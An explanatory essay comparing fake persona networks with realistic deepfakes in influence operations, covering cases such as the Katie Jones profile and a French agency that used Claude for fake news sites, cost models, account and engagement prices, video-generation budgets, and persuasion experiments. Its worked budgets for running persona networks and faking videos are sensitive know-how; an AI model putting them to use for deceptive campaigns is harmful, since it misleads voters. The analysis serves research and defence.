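# Are cheap fake personas more dangerous than realistic deepfakes in influence operations?

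## The two tactics and how to compare them

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, state media and political campaigners run such operations, as do private firms that sell the work to clients, a trade investigators call influence-as-a-service. An operator can mislead people about who is speaking by inventing many individuals who seem to hold a view, or about what happened by fabricating realistic audio or video of events and real people. Researchers have argued since the late 2010s about which tactic is more worrying.

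Both kinds of operation go through roughly the same stages. The operator makes content, obtains accounts or websites to publish it from, and distributes it. The operation's success then depends on whether real people notice the content and share it. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) proposed a phase-by-phase model to help investigators disrupt operations sooner and compare findings more easily.

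*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes a case that shows the stages in order. A French advertising agency used Claude to write or rewrite news stories, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on around 70 fake news sites. It credited the articles to invented journalists, gave each site an X account, and added more than 250 other accounts to comment and share. The last stage mostly failed because few real readers responded. Anthropic could see the articles being written but had to rely on public sources for what happened next, whereas a social media company usually sees an operation only once its posts are circulating.

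### Invented people and fabricated events

A fake persona is an invented person, with a name, picture, history and posts, whom an operator presents as real. A persona network is a group of many fake personas that one operator runs so that they seem independent. Platforms call this coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning accounts that work together while misleading others about who runs them. Staff can run the accounts by hand, or the operator can use AI agents, which are language models set up to plan and carry out a series of actions with little human direction.

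A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. *The Role of Deepfakes in Malign Influence Campaigns* (Giles, Hartmann and Mustaffa, 2019), a study for a NATO-affiliated research centre, describes the technique behind many early examples, the generative adversarial network (GAN). One neural network produces an image, a second assesses whether it looks plausible, and the first keeps refining its output in response. A cheapfake is real footage that has been cut, slowed or miscaptioned to mislead, without the use of AI. The best-known early cheapfake was a doctored video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, look drunk.

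A persona can post only true statements and still deceive, because the lie is about who is speaking. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran fake American accounts. Darren Linvill, who studies Russian disinformation at Clemson University, told Axios that the company had barely used anything one could truly call fake news after early 2015 (*Why the deepfakes threat is shallow*, 2019). Such posts give fact-checkers few false claims to rebut. A fabricated speech is easier to expose, since anyone who finds the original footage can compare the two.

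An operator can increase the number of invented identities without making the media more realistic, and vice versa. One cluster of pro-Chinese Twitter accounts had several invented identities but no realism, with cartoon cats as profile pictures. A lip-synced video of Barack Obama needs a great deal of realism but no invented identity. The French agency's 250 commenters combined the two, since many had lifelike AI-generated portraits. Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, called such networks "synthetic social botnets" and expected them to be harder to expose than the bots of the time.

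The number of deepfake cases depends on the definition. Bateman uses "deepfake" only for video and audio and places invented faces in the wider category of synthetic media, while Giles and colleagues include still portraits. Under the broader definition, many operations use deepfakes without fabricating an event.

### Katie Jones

A single LinkedIn profile combined the two tactics in 2019. It described Katie Jones, a woman in her thirties, as a Russia and Eurasia fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, with degrees from the University of Michigan. *Experts*, an Associated Press investigation (Satter, 2019), found that the think tank employed nobody of that name and that the university could find no such graduate. Fifty-two people had accepted invitations to connect with the profile, including a deputy assistant secretary of state, a senior aide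 to a senator, and Paul Winfree, an economist then being considered for a seat on the Federal Reserve's board.

Her photograph did not show a real person. Hao Li, a computer graphics researcher at the University of Southern California, pointed to inconsistencies around the eyes, a glow around the hair and smudges on the left cheek, and said he would bet money that a GAN had produced it. Giles and colleagues think this may be the first publicly documented use of such an image in a malign influence campaign.

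The synthetic face probably contributed little. Winfree told Satter that he accepted every request he got. Lionel Fatton, who teaches East Asian affairs in Geneva, hesitated because he did not know her, then thought "What's the harm?" Each acceptance also made her look more credible to the next person. One US Army officer admitted to clicking because of her looks, but a stolen photograph of a real woman might have had the same effect on him. Her biography was what first aroused suspicion. Keir Giles, a Russia specialist in London and later the lead author of the NATO study, received an invitation and reasoned that he ought to have heard of anyone who had worked on his subject for years.

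Nobody has established who made the profile or why. The contacts Satter interviewed denied receiving any direct messages from her, and experts who reviewed the account thought it was typical of espionage, which has a different aim from swaying opinion. Giles and colleagues list other possibilities, including mapping a professional network, a trial run, or a joke. The case is therefore good evidence that one invented person can get into an expert community, but it doesn't show whether such a person can persuade anyone.

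### From the troll farm to the first deepfakes

Persona networks used to depend on human labour. The Internet Research Agency, based in St Petersburg and financed by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, had an estimated 400 employees in 2015, working 12-hour shifts. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* collects accounts from former staff, including Ludmila Savchuk, who recalled a quota per shift of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts. According to documents leaked in 2014, each worker had to maintain six Facebook accounts and ten Twitter accounts. Much of the writing was padding about cakes or favourite songs. Writers received the political line each morning as a "technical task" and mixed it in with this other material.

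The material the committee examined included over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets by the agency's staff. The agency spent about $1.25 million a month. Staff posing as American activists also persuaded some real Americans to sign petitions and help with rallies, but this doesn't show whether the posts changed anyone's opinions.

Deepfakes emerged during the same period. The first GAN dates from 2014, and the word "deepfake" from 2017, when internet users began putting female celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. An app for making such clips followed in early 2018. That year two American law professors, quoted by Giles and colleagues, warned that a fake could swing an election if its maker released it early enough to spread but too late for the victim to debunk it. In June 2019, on the day Satter's story came out, US lawmakers held their first hearing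 devoted mainly to artificially generated imagery.

Specialists in disinformation were often less alarmed. Camille François of Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, told Axios that well-funded campaigns avoided fabrication because it was inefficient. Instead, they used existing divisive material or put old pictures in a false context. To deny a chemical attack, for instance, someone could post a photograph of the same place taken before it happened. Giles and colleagues noted that convincing video forgery was already affordable by early 2017, when audiences were least prepared for it, yet the expected wave of fake videos of politicians had not come. They also thought that a debunked fake could discredit the accounts an operator relies on to spread material. On scale, they worried about text generators that could replace hired trolls and supply "an entire fake public".

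Part of the sceptics' case is weaker now that realistic video is also cheap to make. The argument about debunking is harder to dismiss because it never depended on price.

### Four yardsticks and a formula

To some extent, the two camps were discussing different problems. The law professors were thinking of a single disastrous week, while François was thinking of running a campaign over years. "More dangerous" can mean at least four things.

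"Cheap" can mean a lower cost per real person reached. Reach is the number of real people who see the material, not counting the operation's own accounts. Artificial views add nothing to it. In the files of a commercial platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, for example, Anthropic found a request for one million such views on the prime minister's account. Cost includes both the initial outlay and the marginal cost, which is the cost of one more post, account or video. The marginal cost of another post from an established persona is very low, while a debunked video can't be reused in this way.

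"More dangerous" can also mean more persuasive. The persuasion effect is the average change in belief or attitude that exposure causes, usually measured in percentage points against a control group that did not see the material. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) calls for this kind of comparison because it defines influence as a change in behaviour relative to what would have happened anyway, and treats platform metrics as only steps towards estimating that change. The managers in St Petersburg, who were "obsessed with statistics" such as page views and clicks, were tracking those intermediate steps.

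"More dangerous" can also mean that an operation lasts longer, continuing for months before anyone detects and removes it. Finally, it can refer to the worst single outcome a tactic could plausibly produce, such as a panic, a riot or a corrupted vote.

The first two yardsticks combine into a simple formula:

cost per changed mind = cost ÷ (reach × persuasion effect)

In an invented example, a persona network costs $20,000, reaches 400,000 people and moves their opinion by 0.1 percentage points. That comes to 5 cents per person reached, and about 400 changed minds at $50 each. A deepfake costs $5,000, reaches 50,000 people and moves their opinion by 1 point, which comes to 10 cents per person reached and about 500 changed minds at $10 each. The network is cheaper per person reached, but the deepfake is cheaper per changed mind. If the platform takes the video down early, the deepfake loses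 that advantage because it reaches fewer people. With only 5,000 viewers, it changes 50 minds at $100 each, twice the network's cost.

The formula treats the persuasion effect as constant, although an audience that already agrees can't be persuaded much further. It also counts every changed mind equally, so it doesn't capture the harm of a forgery that deceives one military commander at a critical moment. Finally, it omits the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. Giles and colleagues predicted in 2019 that genuine recordings would become easier to dismiss as people heard more about deepfakes. A person can dismiss a recording this way without paying for a fake or showing one to anybody.

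### The Breakout Scale

While an operation is still running, outside investigators can seldom measure its reach properly, let alone its effect. *The Breakout Scale*, Nimmo's 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution, offers a substitute that anyone can observe, which is how many communities the material has entered and on how many platforms. A community here is a group of like-minded people with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or a local paper's readers. Platforms include newspapers and broadcasters as well as social media. Most of the examples below come from a later essay by Nimmo in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022).

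| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost each other while no other user reposts them |
| Two | One community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
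| Three | Several communities across several social media platforms | The pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in several countries began sharing its posts |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat the material uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Internet Research Agency accounts |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other high-profile people amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
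| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had run |

Nimmo ranks a celebrity above a newspaper because a candidate's remark prompts coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star reaches people who never follow the news. In the later essay, he tightened Category Six to require that an operation cause a direct real-world effect or pose a credible risk of one. A generic threat with no sign of the means to carry it out does not count.

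The categories describe single moments in a campaign better than whole campaigns. In November 2020, one Spamouflage video appeared on three platforms, but only the network's own accounts with cat pictures shared it, which made it a Category Two moment. Another video, about the pandemic in the United States, rose to Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers.

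Nimmo states that the scale measures potential impact. Material must be seen to have any effect, but even material that millions see may change nothing. A category therefore roughly indicates reach and, at the top of the scale, the worst outcome so far. It does not measure cost or persuasion. Anthropic still used the scale in 2026, when it rated the French agency's network Category Two.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale works for operations that seek virality but falls short for those in which personas build relationships and settle into a community, since these don't need wide exposure. Katie Jones, with 52 contacts on one site, would rank at or near the bottom, and the scale would not reflect that one of those contacts was a senior State Department official.

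## What each tactic costs

An operator running a persona network pays for posts, accounts and staff to manage both, while one fabricating an event pays mainly for a single piece of media. Around 2020 the network seemed clearly cheaper, because a hired writer could produce a comment for well under a dollar, while a convincing video took specialists months. The costs of both tactics have since fallen sharply.

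### Posts

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares a propagandist's cost of paying people to write short posts with the cost of having a language model draft them for people to check. The cost of a human-written post is the writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts written in an hour. Job adverts and press reports about the Internet Research Agency and a similar Russian organisation implied wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and quotas of 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post cost between $0.06 and $1.91. Musser drew values at random from both ranges and got a mean of about $0.44 per post.

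A language model changes the sum in three ways. A person can check a draft α times as fast as they could write the post, so each check costs w/(αL). Running the model costs a small fee per draft, the inference cost, or IC. And only a share p of the drafts are usable, so the operator pays for 1/p drafts to get one post. The model saves money when

(w/(αL) + IC) / p < w/L

Suppose that checking a draft is five times as fast as writing a post, half the drafts are usable and each draft costs a cent to generate. A human-written post costs $0.44 on average, so checking one draft costs $0.088, and generating it brings the total to $0.098. Each usable post takes two drafts, so it costs about $0.20, less than half as much as a human-written one. With the same checking speed and generation cost, the model would break even if only 22% of its drafts were usable.

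Musser's own break-even point was about 25%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 51%. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from α, which he let vary between 2 and 10. He had no data on propagandists, so he took the range from studies of programmers using AI code suggestions. The largest saving he reports is about 70%. A model with 75% usable drafts would save around $3 million over a campaign of 10 million posts, though the interval runs from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Campaigns of that size have existed, since Musser estimated from the sizes of the data files Twitter released that accounts linked to Serbia and to Saudi Arabia had each posted about 17 million tweets.

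Musser also asked whether AI companies could make this expensive by monitoring for misuse and closing accounts. He assumed that each closure would cost the operator between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, or about $7 on average. If the only alternative were human writers, a company would have to catch about 4% of all outputs to drive the operator away. But an operator can also download an open model, which nobody monitors. If that model is 90% as reliable as the monitored one, monitoring adds less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-post campaign, compared with as much as $3.5 million when no open model exists. These estimates are rough; in his sensitivity analysis, the added cost for a similar pair of models is $740,000, with an interval from $44,000 to $3 million. Training a large model from scratch, which he priced at $4.6 million, would pay off only for an operator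 planning more than 410 million posts.

Musser's prices are out of date. He used OpenAI's GPT-4 rate of $60 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or about a quarter of a cent for a 40-token post. In August 2026, Google charged developers $2.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheaper models. A 40-token post then costs about $0.0004, including 1,000 tokens of instructions and context billed at the lower input rate.

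With that fee, the cost per post in the worked example falls only from $0.20 to $0.18, because nearly all of the original cost was for the checker's time. If a more reliable model makes 95% of drafts usable, the cost drops to about $0.09. Removing the checker saves the most, bringing the cost per post down to roughly a thousandth of what a human writer would charge. In 2023 Musser thought few operators would do this, except in campaigns meant only to distract, where the quality of each post hardly matters.

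His model leaves out the accounts. Musser notes that maintaining a large stock of them often costs more than producing the content.

### Accounts

Most platforms ask new users to enter a code texted to a phone number. Vendors in a grey market sell these verifications in bulk. In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (*Science*, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues studied this market using a price index they built, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index. It tracks listed prices and available stock for more than 500 platforms in every country. The team identified 17 vendors, shortlisted the ten with the most web traffic, and calculates the index from four of those ten at any one time.

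The averages below cover July 2024 to July 2025 and come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Country | Average price of one verification | Platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
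| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Meta | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. They argue that regulating SIM cards could discourage manipulation in other countries. Britain has already banned the "SIM farms" that supply much of this trade. On most large social platforms, though, getting past the first barrier to creating a fake persona costs about as much as a text message.

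Buyers do not always get a working account for the listed price. When researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the gap was due to the type of phone number supplied. If buyers pay for every attempt, a verification listed at 10 cents costs about 48 cents per working account at the lower success rate and about 11 cents at the higher one.

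To look for signs of political buyers, the team also compared prices on eight platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections. Telegram accounts rose in price by an average of 12% and WhatsApp accounts by 15%. The team found no link between elections and prices on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so an operator needs numbers from the country holding the vote. A Facebook account registered in Russia can discuss an American election without most users noticing.

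That pattern is consistent with a surge in demand from influence operations, but we can't tell from prices who is buying. Dek also says that state operators often rely on their own closed infrastructure, which no market index would cover. The increase hardly matters to a buyer, since a 12% rise in the price of a Telegram account is about 11 cents.

Two further estimates put bounds around the Cambridge prices. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, show why the real cost can be lower. One phone number can often verify several accounts, yet most estimates charge the full price of a number to each account. If a number costs K and supports m accounts, and each account also has a cost c of its own, then g accounts cost

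K × (g/m, rounded up) + g × c

instead of g × (K + c). In an invented case with $1 numbers, five accounts per number and 5 cents of separate cost per account, 1,000 accounts come to $250, while the per-account estimate is $1,050. Using published phone-verification prices, Maleki and colleagues found that per-account estimates overstate the cost by a factor of between 1.6 and 4.3.

Platforms can raise the cost of fake accounts by setting stricter requirements. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) studies the manipulation of Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate each other's fact-checks. Raters need a phone number from a trusted carrier, which the paper estimates would cost about $3 a month per account, based on cheap prepaid plans. That is roughly 30 times the average price of an ordinary X verification, but still small for anyone with a political budget.

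### Bought engagement

Instead of running accounts, an operator can pay for activity from accounts that someone else runs. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a study for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, tested this in autumn 2025. The researchers bought fake engagement from commercial providers for 126 of their own non-political posts on seven platforms. They received 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, which they traced to 30,011 fake accounts.

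The study reports a total cost of €252, which would be about a quarter of a cent per item. It reports the same total for a separate advertising test, so one of the two figures may be wrong. In an earlier round of the experiment, NATO StratCom COE paid €300 for 3,530 comments, 25,750 likes, 20,000 views and 5,100 followers. If the €252 figure is correct, a buyer now gets about five times as many comments for a similar sum.

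The researchers also found that ready-made accounts were cheap, averaging about one euro cent for Instagram and X and around 70 cents for the Russian network VKontakte. The Instagram and X prices are lower than what Cambridge found for verification alone, which makes sense if sellers use one phone number for several accounts.

None of this bought activity counts as reach, but the advertising test comes closer. The team bought fake accounts already set up for advertising, where it could find them, and used them to run sponsored posts. For €130, it received 200 likes and 206,234 views, or 63 cents per thousand views. These came from the platforms showing the adverts, not from an order for fake views. One person can account for several views, and a rate of one like per thousand suggests that few viewers cared. Even so, this is the best figure here for the price of showing something to real people,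 and it would be the same for a persona's post or a deepfake.

The sellers' income appears modest. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit estimated from the cryptocurrency payments that one provider, apparently based in Russia, received about $265,000 between November 2023 and November 2025. That is around $11,000 a month, less than a hundredth of the Internet Research Agency's spending. The investigators could fully trace only four of the ten test payments, so they may have missed income.

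### The older case against deepfakes

In *Deepfakes*, another paper for the Riga centre, Hwang (2020) explained why political deepfakes had been rarer than people expected. The maker needed enough footage or recordings of the target to train a model, and graphics processors costing a few thousand dollars each. State-of-the-art work had used as many as eight. The software was mostly free, but someone had to know how to build and train the model. Hwang concluded that the benefit to a disinformation campaign did not yet justify the expense and effort.

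The comparison with cheapfakes strengthened this argument. Hwang's example is a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman that circulated with a caption identifying her as the US congresswoman Ilhan Omar, who was not born until 1982. Making it took only an old picture and one false sentence. Hwang also said, in remarks reported in ETCentric's *Quality of Deepfakes and Textfakes Increase Potential Impact*, that the Internet Research Agency and others "accomplish a lot with cheap labor" and probably had little to gain from even small AI projects.

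*Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (Helmus, 2022) describes what it took to make a series of deepfake videos of the actor Tom Cruise in 2021. The makers trained their models for two months on many hours of genuine footage, using two graphics processors that cost upward of $5,795 each. They then checked the result frame by frame for unnatural eye movements. They also needed a talented actor who could imitate Cruise's mannerisms. The processors alone cost as much as about 26,000 posts at Musser's rate for human-written posts.

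Peter Carlyon used the same example in RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023). He argued that people spreading disinformation would usually find conventional media easier, given the effort and expense of deepfakes. He pointed to the war between Israel and Hamas, where old footage with false captions was common and convincing deepfakes were scarce.

By then the example was more than two years old, and Hwang had never expected the costs to last. He pointed out in 2020 that training a model is hard, but anyone can copy the finished software or build it into an app. Face-swapping was already available in apps. In a second paper that year, for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hwang predicted that crude deepfakes would get easier to make but that detection could largely contain them. He worried more about custom-made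 fakes from sophisticated actors. He thought even a moderately funded campaign could afford one, but that training time, a shortage of data on the target and the need to avoid being traced would limit their use.

### Video prices in 2026

Anyone can now rent a ready-made video model by the second. Google released Veo 3.1 Lite in spring 2026 at a starting price of $0.05 per second of 720p video. The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half* reported that Google was also cutting the 720p price of the next model up, Veo 3.1 Fast, from $0.15 to $0.10 a second. Google's August price list still showed $0.05 for Lite, including sound. Standard Veo 3.1 cost $0.40 a second, or $0.60 in 4K, and Gemini Omni Flash, a newer model that can also edit video, cost about $0.10.

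A minute of raw video costs $3 on the cheapest model and $24 on the standard one. Synthetic speech costs about 3 cents a minute on Google's price list.

These prices are a better guide to the cost of inventing a scene, such as a riot or an explosion, than to the cost of faking a speech by a named politician. They don't show which requests a developer refuses, and someone who needs a particular face or voice may have to use other tools. But realistic video in general no longer requires the two months of training and dedicated hardware that made the Tom Cruise project expensive.

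### Two budgets

We can use these figures to price both tactics on the same terms. Our example is a network of 1,000 personas that each post five times a day for 30 days, for a total of 150,000 posts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that platforms had removed 50.4% of the fake accounts in their test after five weeks, so we assume that the operator loses half the accounts during the month and needs 1,500 in all. One manager works full time at $10 an hour, slightly above the top of Musser's wage range. In the low budget, each account costs 10 cents and nobody checks the posts. In the high budget, each account has a $3 phone plan and people check every post for 18 cents.

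| 1,000 personas for a month | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 accounts | $150 | $4,500 |
| 1,500 AI-generated portraits | $50 | $50 |
| 150,000 posts | $60 | $27,000 |
| One manager, 160 hours | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Total | $1,860 | $33,150 |

For comparison, human writers would charge about $66,000 for the posts alone.

A one-minute fake video requires eight clips, since Veo 3.1 Lite makes clips of up to eight seconds, according to Google's *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*. Most attempts will have flaws, such as a garbled street sign or a hand with too many fingers. Assuming 20 takes per clip, the maker generates 1,280 seconds of video. The low budget uses the Lite model and the high budget uses standard Veo 3.1. Both include 20 hours for an editor at the same $10 an hour.

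| A one-minute fake video | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 seconds of generated video | $64 | $512 |
| One editor, 20 hours | $200 | $200 |
| Total | $264 | $712 |

On these assumptions, even the more expensive video costs less than half as much as the cheaper persona network, so fake personas are no longer cheaper to produce than realistic deepfakes.

The result depends heavily on wages, though. Without the manager, the cheap network costs $260, or 26 cents per persona. That is about four times the $64 cost of generating the video on the Lite model and about half the $512 cost on the standard model. An operator whose software could run 1,000 accounts unattended would find the two tactics about equally cheap. Generating more takes could also make the video the more expensive tactic, since 100 takes per clip on standard Veo 3.1 would cost $2,560 before any editing.

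Each additional post is still far cheaper to produce than a video. An operator could generate about 160,000 unchecked posts for the $64 it takes to generate the cheap video. A network is expensive because the operator also has to pay every month for everything else it needs, especially staff.

### What the budgets leave out

Neither budget covers the cost of reaching an audience. A finished video reaches nobody until someone with followers shares it or the operator buys advertising. At the rate in the Riga test, a million views would cost about €630, more than the video itself. That test used only harmless posts, so a political video might face stricter checks. A thousand new personas also start without followers, and the French agency's commenters drew little response from real readers. An operator may also want a persona network to launch a deepfake, and would then have to pay for both.

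The budgets also understate the cost of losing accounts. Replacing an account's verification costs ten cents, but that doesn't replace the months of posts and contacts that made a persona believable. The budgets assume that half the accounts disappear steadily over the month, which fits bulk engagement sellers better than a carefully built network. If a platform identifies such a network and removes all of it in one day, the operator loses everything spent on building it.

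Skilled staff are probably the largest omission. Ten dollars an hour won't hire someone who knows which local quarrel to exploit or what a regional politician would plausibly say. A convincing deepfake needs similar knowledge, since the scene has to fit where the target was and what they were doing at the time. Musser cites a press estimate that the Internet Research Agency's 2014 budget was about $10 million, with only half earmarked for cash payments, most likely salaries, as well as public contracts under which governments had paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations. Buyers at that level are paying for planning, management and secrecy, so cheaper text or video reduces only a small part of the bill.

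Operators may not switch to deepfakes just because they are cheap to make. Musser doubts that propagandists always look for the cheapest method. Russian operations still made little use of deepfakes long after the technology existed, and AI-generated images became common in disinformation only once people could make them by typing a description. He suggests that ease of use affects propagandists' choices more than technical capability does. If he is right, deepfakes may spread more because making a video no longer requires a specialist than because it costs five cents a second.

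## Experiments on whether deepfakes persuade

Cheap video only helps an operator if it changes what viewers think. Researchers have tested this since 2019 by randomly assigning volunteers to see either a deepfake or something else, then comparing the groups' answers. If the groups are large enough, a clear difference between their answers must come from what they saw.

Each experiment uses its own rating scale, so researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. As a rough guide, if the public were evenly split on a question, a shift of 0.1 SD would move about 4 people in 100 from one side to the other, and a shift of 0.3 SD would move about 12.

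### The first experiments

Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick of Loughborough University published one of the first tests in 2020. They used a video in which the director Jordan Peele makes a synthetic Barack Obama insult Donald Trump, then reveals the trick. They split 2,005 people in Britain into three groups. One saw only the four seconds containing the insult, another saw a 26-second cut without the reveal, and the third saw the full video. They then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name. In the three groups, 15%, 16% and 17% said yes, so leaving out the reveal did not deceive more people. But it left more people unsure, with 35% and 37% answering "I don't know" in the groups that missed the reveal, compared with 28% in the group that saw it.

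Vaccari and Chadwick argued that this uncertainty lowers trust in news on social media, and *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review, lists their experiment as evidence of such harm. But the estimated drop was only 0.015 points on a four-option scale. The estimate also comes from comparing people who felt unsure with people who didn't, and these groups were not randomly assigned.

In *Do microtargeted deepfakes have real effects on political attitudes*, Dobber and colleagues (2021) showed 278 Dutch people a 13-second clip of a leading Christian Democrat. The control group saw the original interview, and the rest saw a deepfake the team had made, in which he appeared to joke about the crucifixion. The team needed about 25 hours of footage and 12 hours of audio to train the models that produced five seconds of fake speech. Only 12 participants remarked that the video was probably manipulated.

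People who saw the fake rated the politician 4.31 out of 7 on average, against 4.62 in the control group, a difference of about 0.3 SD. They also rated his party slightly lower, but by too little to rule out chance. The gap in ratings of the politician was about 0.1 points among Christians and 0.5 among non-religious participants, although the team had expected a larger effect on Christians, the group an operator would target with adverts. The prediction held only among very religious Christians who had voted for the party, of whom 14 saw the fake and 10 the original. The difference in their ratings of the politician is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which is weak evidence that microtargeting works.

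### Belief and attitude

A video can convince someone that an event happened without changing their mind about anything else. A voter may believe that a senator made an outrageous remark and still support the senator. Conversely, a viewer may doubt a clip but still think a little less of the person in it.

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, measured belief and persuasion separately. They recruited 7,609 Americans and used 72 real clips, made up of 48 political adverts and 24 popular YouTube videos about Covid-19. For each message, a participant watched the clip, read a detailed transcript of it, or received nothing. For a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college, the researchers measured belief by asking whether Sanders had really said that tuition should be free, and persuasion by asking whether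 tuition should be free.

Video had a larger effect on belief than the transcript did, by 0.26 SD for the adverts and 0.28 SD for the Covid clips. Its advantage on attitudes was only 0.08 SD for the adverts and 0.11 SD for the Covid clips. The largest advantage for any clip on attitudes was smaller than the smallest on belief.

"Minimal" in the title describes the absolute size of video's advantage, which looks bigger relative to the effect of text. Compared with showing people nothing, the transcripts moved attitudes by 0.07 SD for the adverts and 0.14 SD for the Covid clips. Adding video's advantage gives about 0.15 and 0.25 SD, so the videos were roughly twice as persuasive as their transcripts. At equal cost and reach, that would halve the cost per changed mind. Wittenberg and colleagues caution that the gap is probably smaller in real life, because someone writing to persuade would produce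 something better than a transcript.

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made a similar comparison with actual deepfakes. In autumn 2020 they showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed of real news about the Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, presented as a deepfake video, fake audio, text or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack advert, or nothing extra. According to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from Lucas's university, WashU, the video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. People who saw the video also liked Warren slightly less than those shown the other formats, but the differences were not statistically significant.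 The video was not significantly more damaging than the attack advert either.

That is good evidence against a large advantage for video, but the experiment could have missed a small one. If the six groups were of equal size, each had about 950 people, and the result would be compatible with a true gap of 4 percentage points between video and text. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, however, lists two experiments by other researchers in which participants rated misinformation as more vivid and credible when it came as a deepfake than when it came as text, with or without a photograph.

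### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

To see what an amateur could achieve, Gillian Murphy and her colleagues asked an undergraduate to make the most convincing political deepfakes he could with publicly available tools. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes how 443 people in Ireland responded to invented stories about two politicians, mixed in with true ones. Among those who read an invented story as text, 6% said they remembered the event, compared with 14% for homemade audio or video and 25% for a better-quality deepfake from a paid service.

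The effects on voting did not follow that order. The paid version lowered participants' willingness to vote for Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, by 23%, and an audio-only version lowered it by 31%. The fakes about Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, had no effect on voting intentions.

Warnings are the obvious remedy, and the EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether such a label neutralises the video. Their first two experiments used a one-minute clip in which John Carter, a fictional local official, seems to admit on a hidden camera that he took a bribe. They made the deepfake by swapping one actor's face for another's. Participants rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 meaning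 "impossible to say". The second experiment, with 275 Americans, gave these averages:

| Video shown | No warning | Reminder that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

A control group that could not hear the confession over the noise of a slot machine gave an average guilt rating of −0.29. Compared with that group, the deepfake raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 points, more than a third as much, with the specific warning. In the first experiment, with 175 people, viewers who had received the warning gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group, a difference of 0.96 standard deviations.

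Some viewers might have distrusted the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who agreed that the video was fake. Of the 52 such viewers in the first experiment, 28 still gave the video's content as a reason for thinking Carter guilty. Viewers also judged him less suitable for public office, by about one standard deviation. Belief and attitude both changed here, as one would expect when participants knew nothing else about him.

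The fictional setting makes these results hard to apply to real politics. The video was the only evidence provided, and in a story a confession usually identifies the culprit. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have lost track of what counted as evidence in a fictional case containing a fictional fake, although none of the written explanations showed signs of such confusion.

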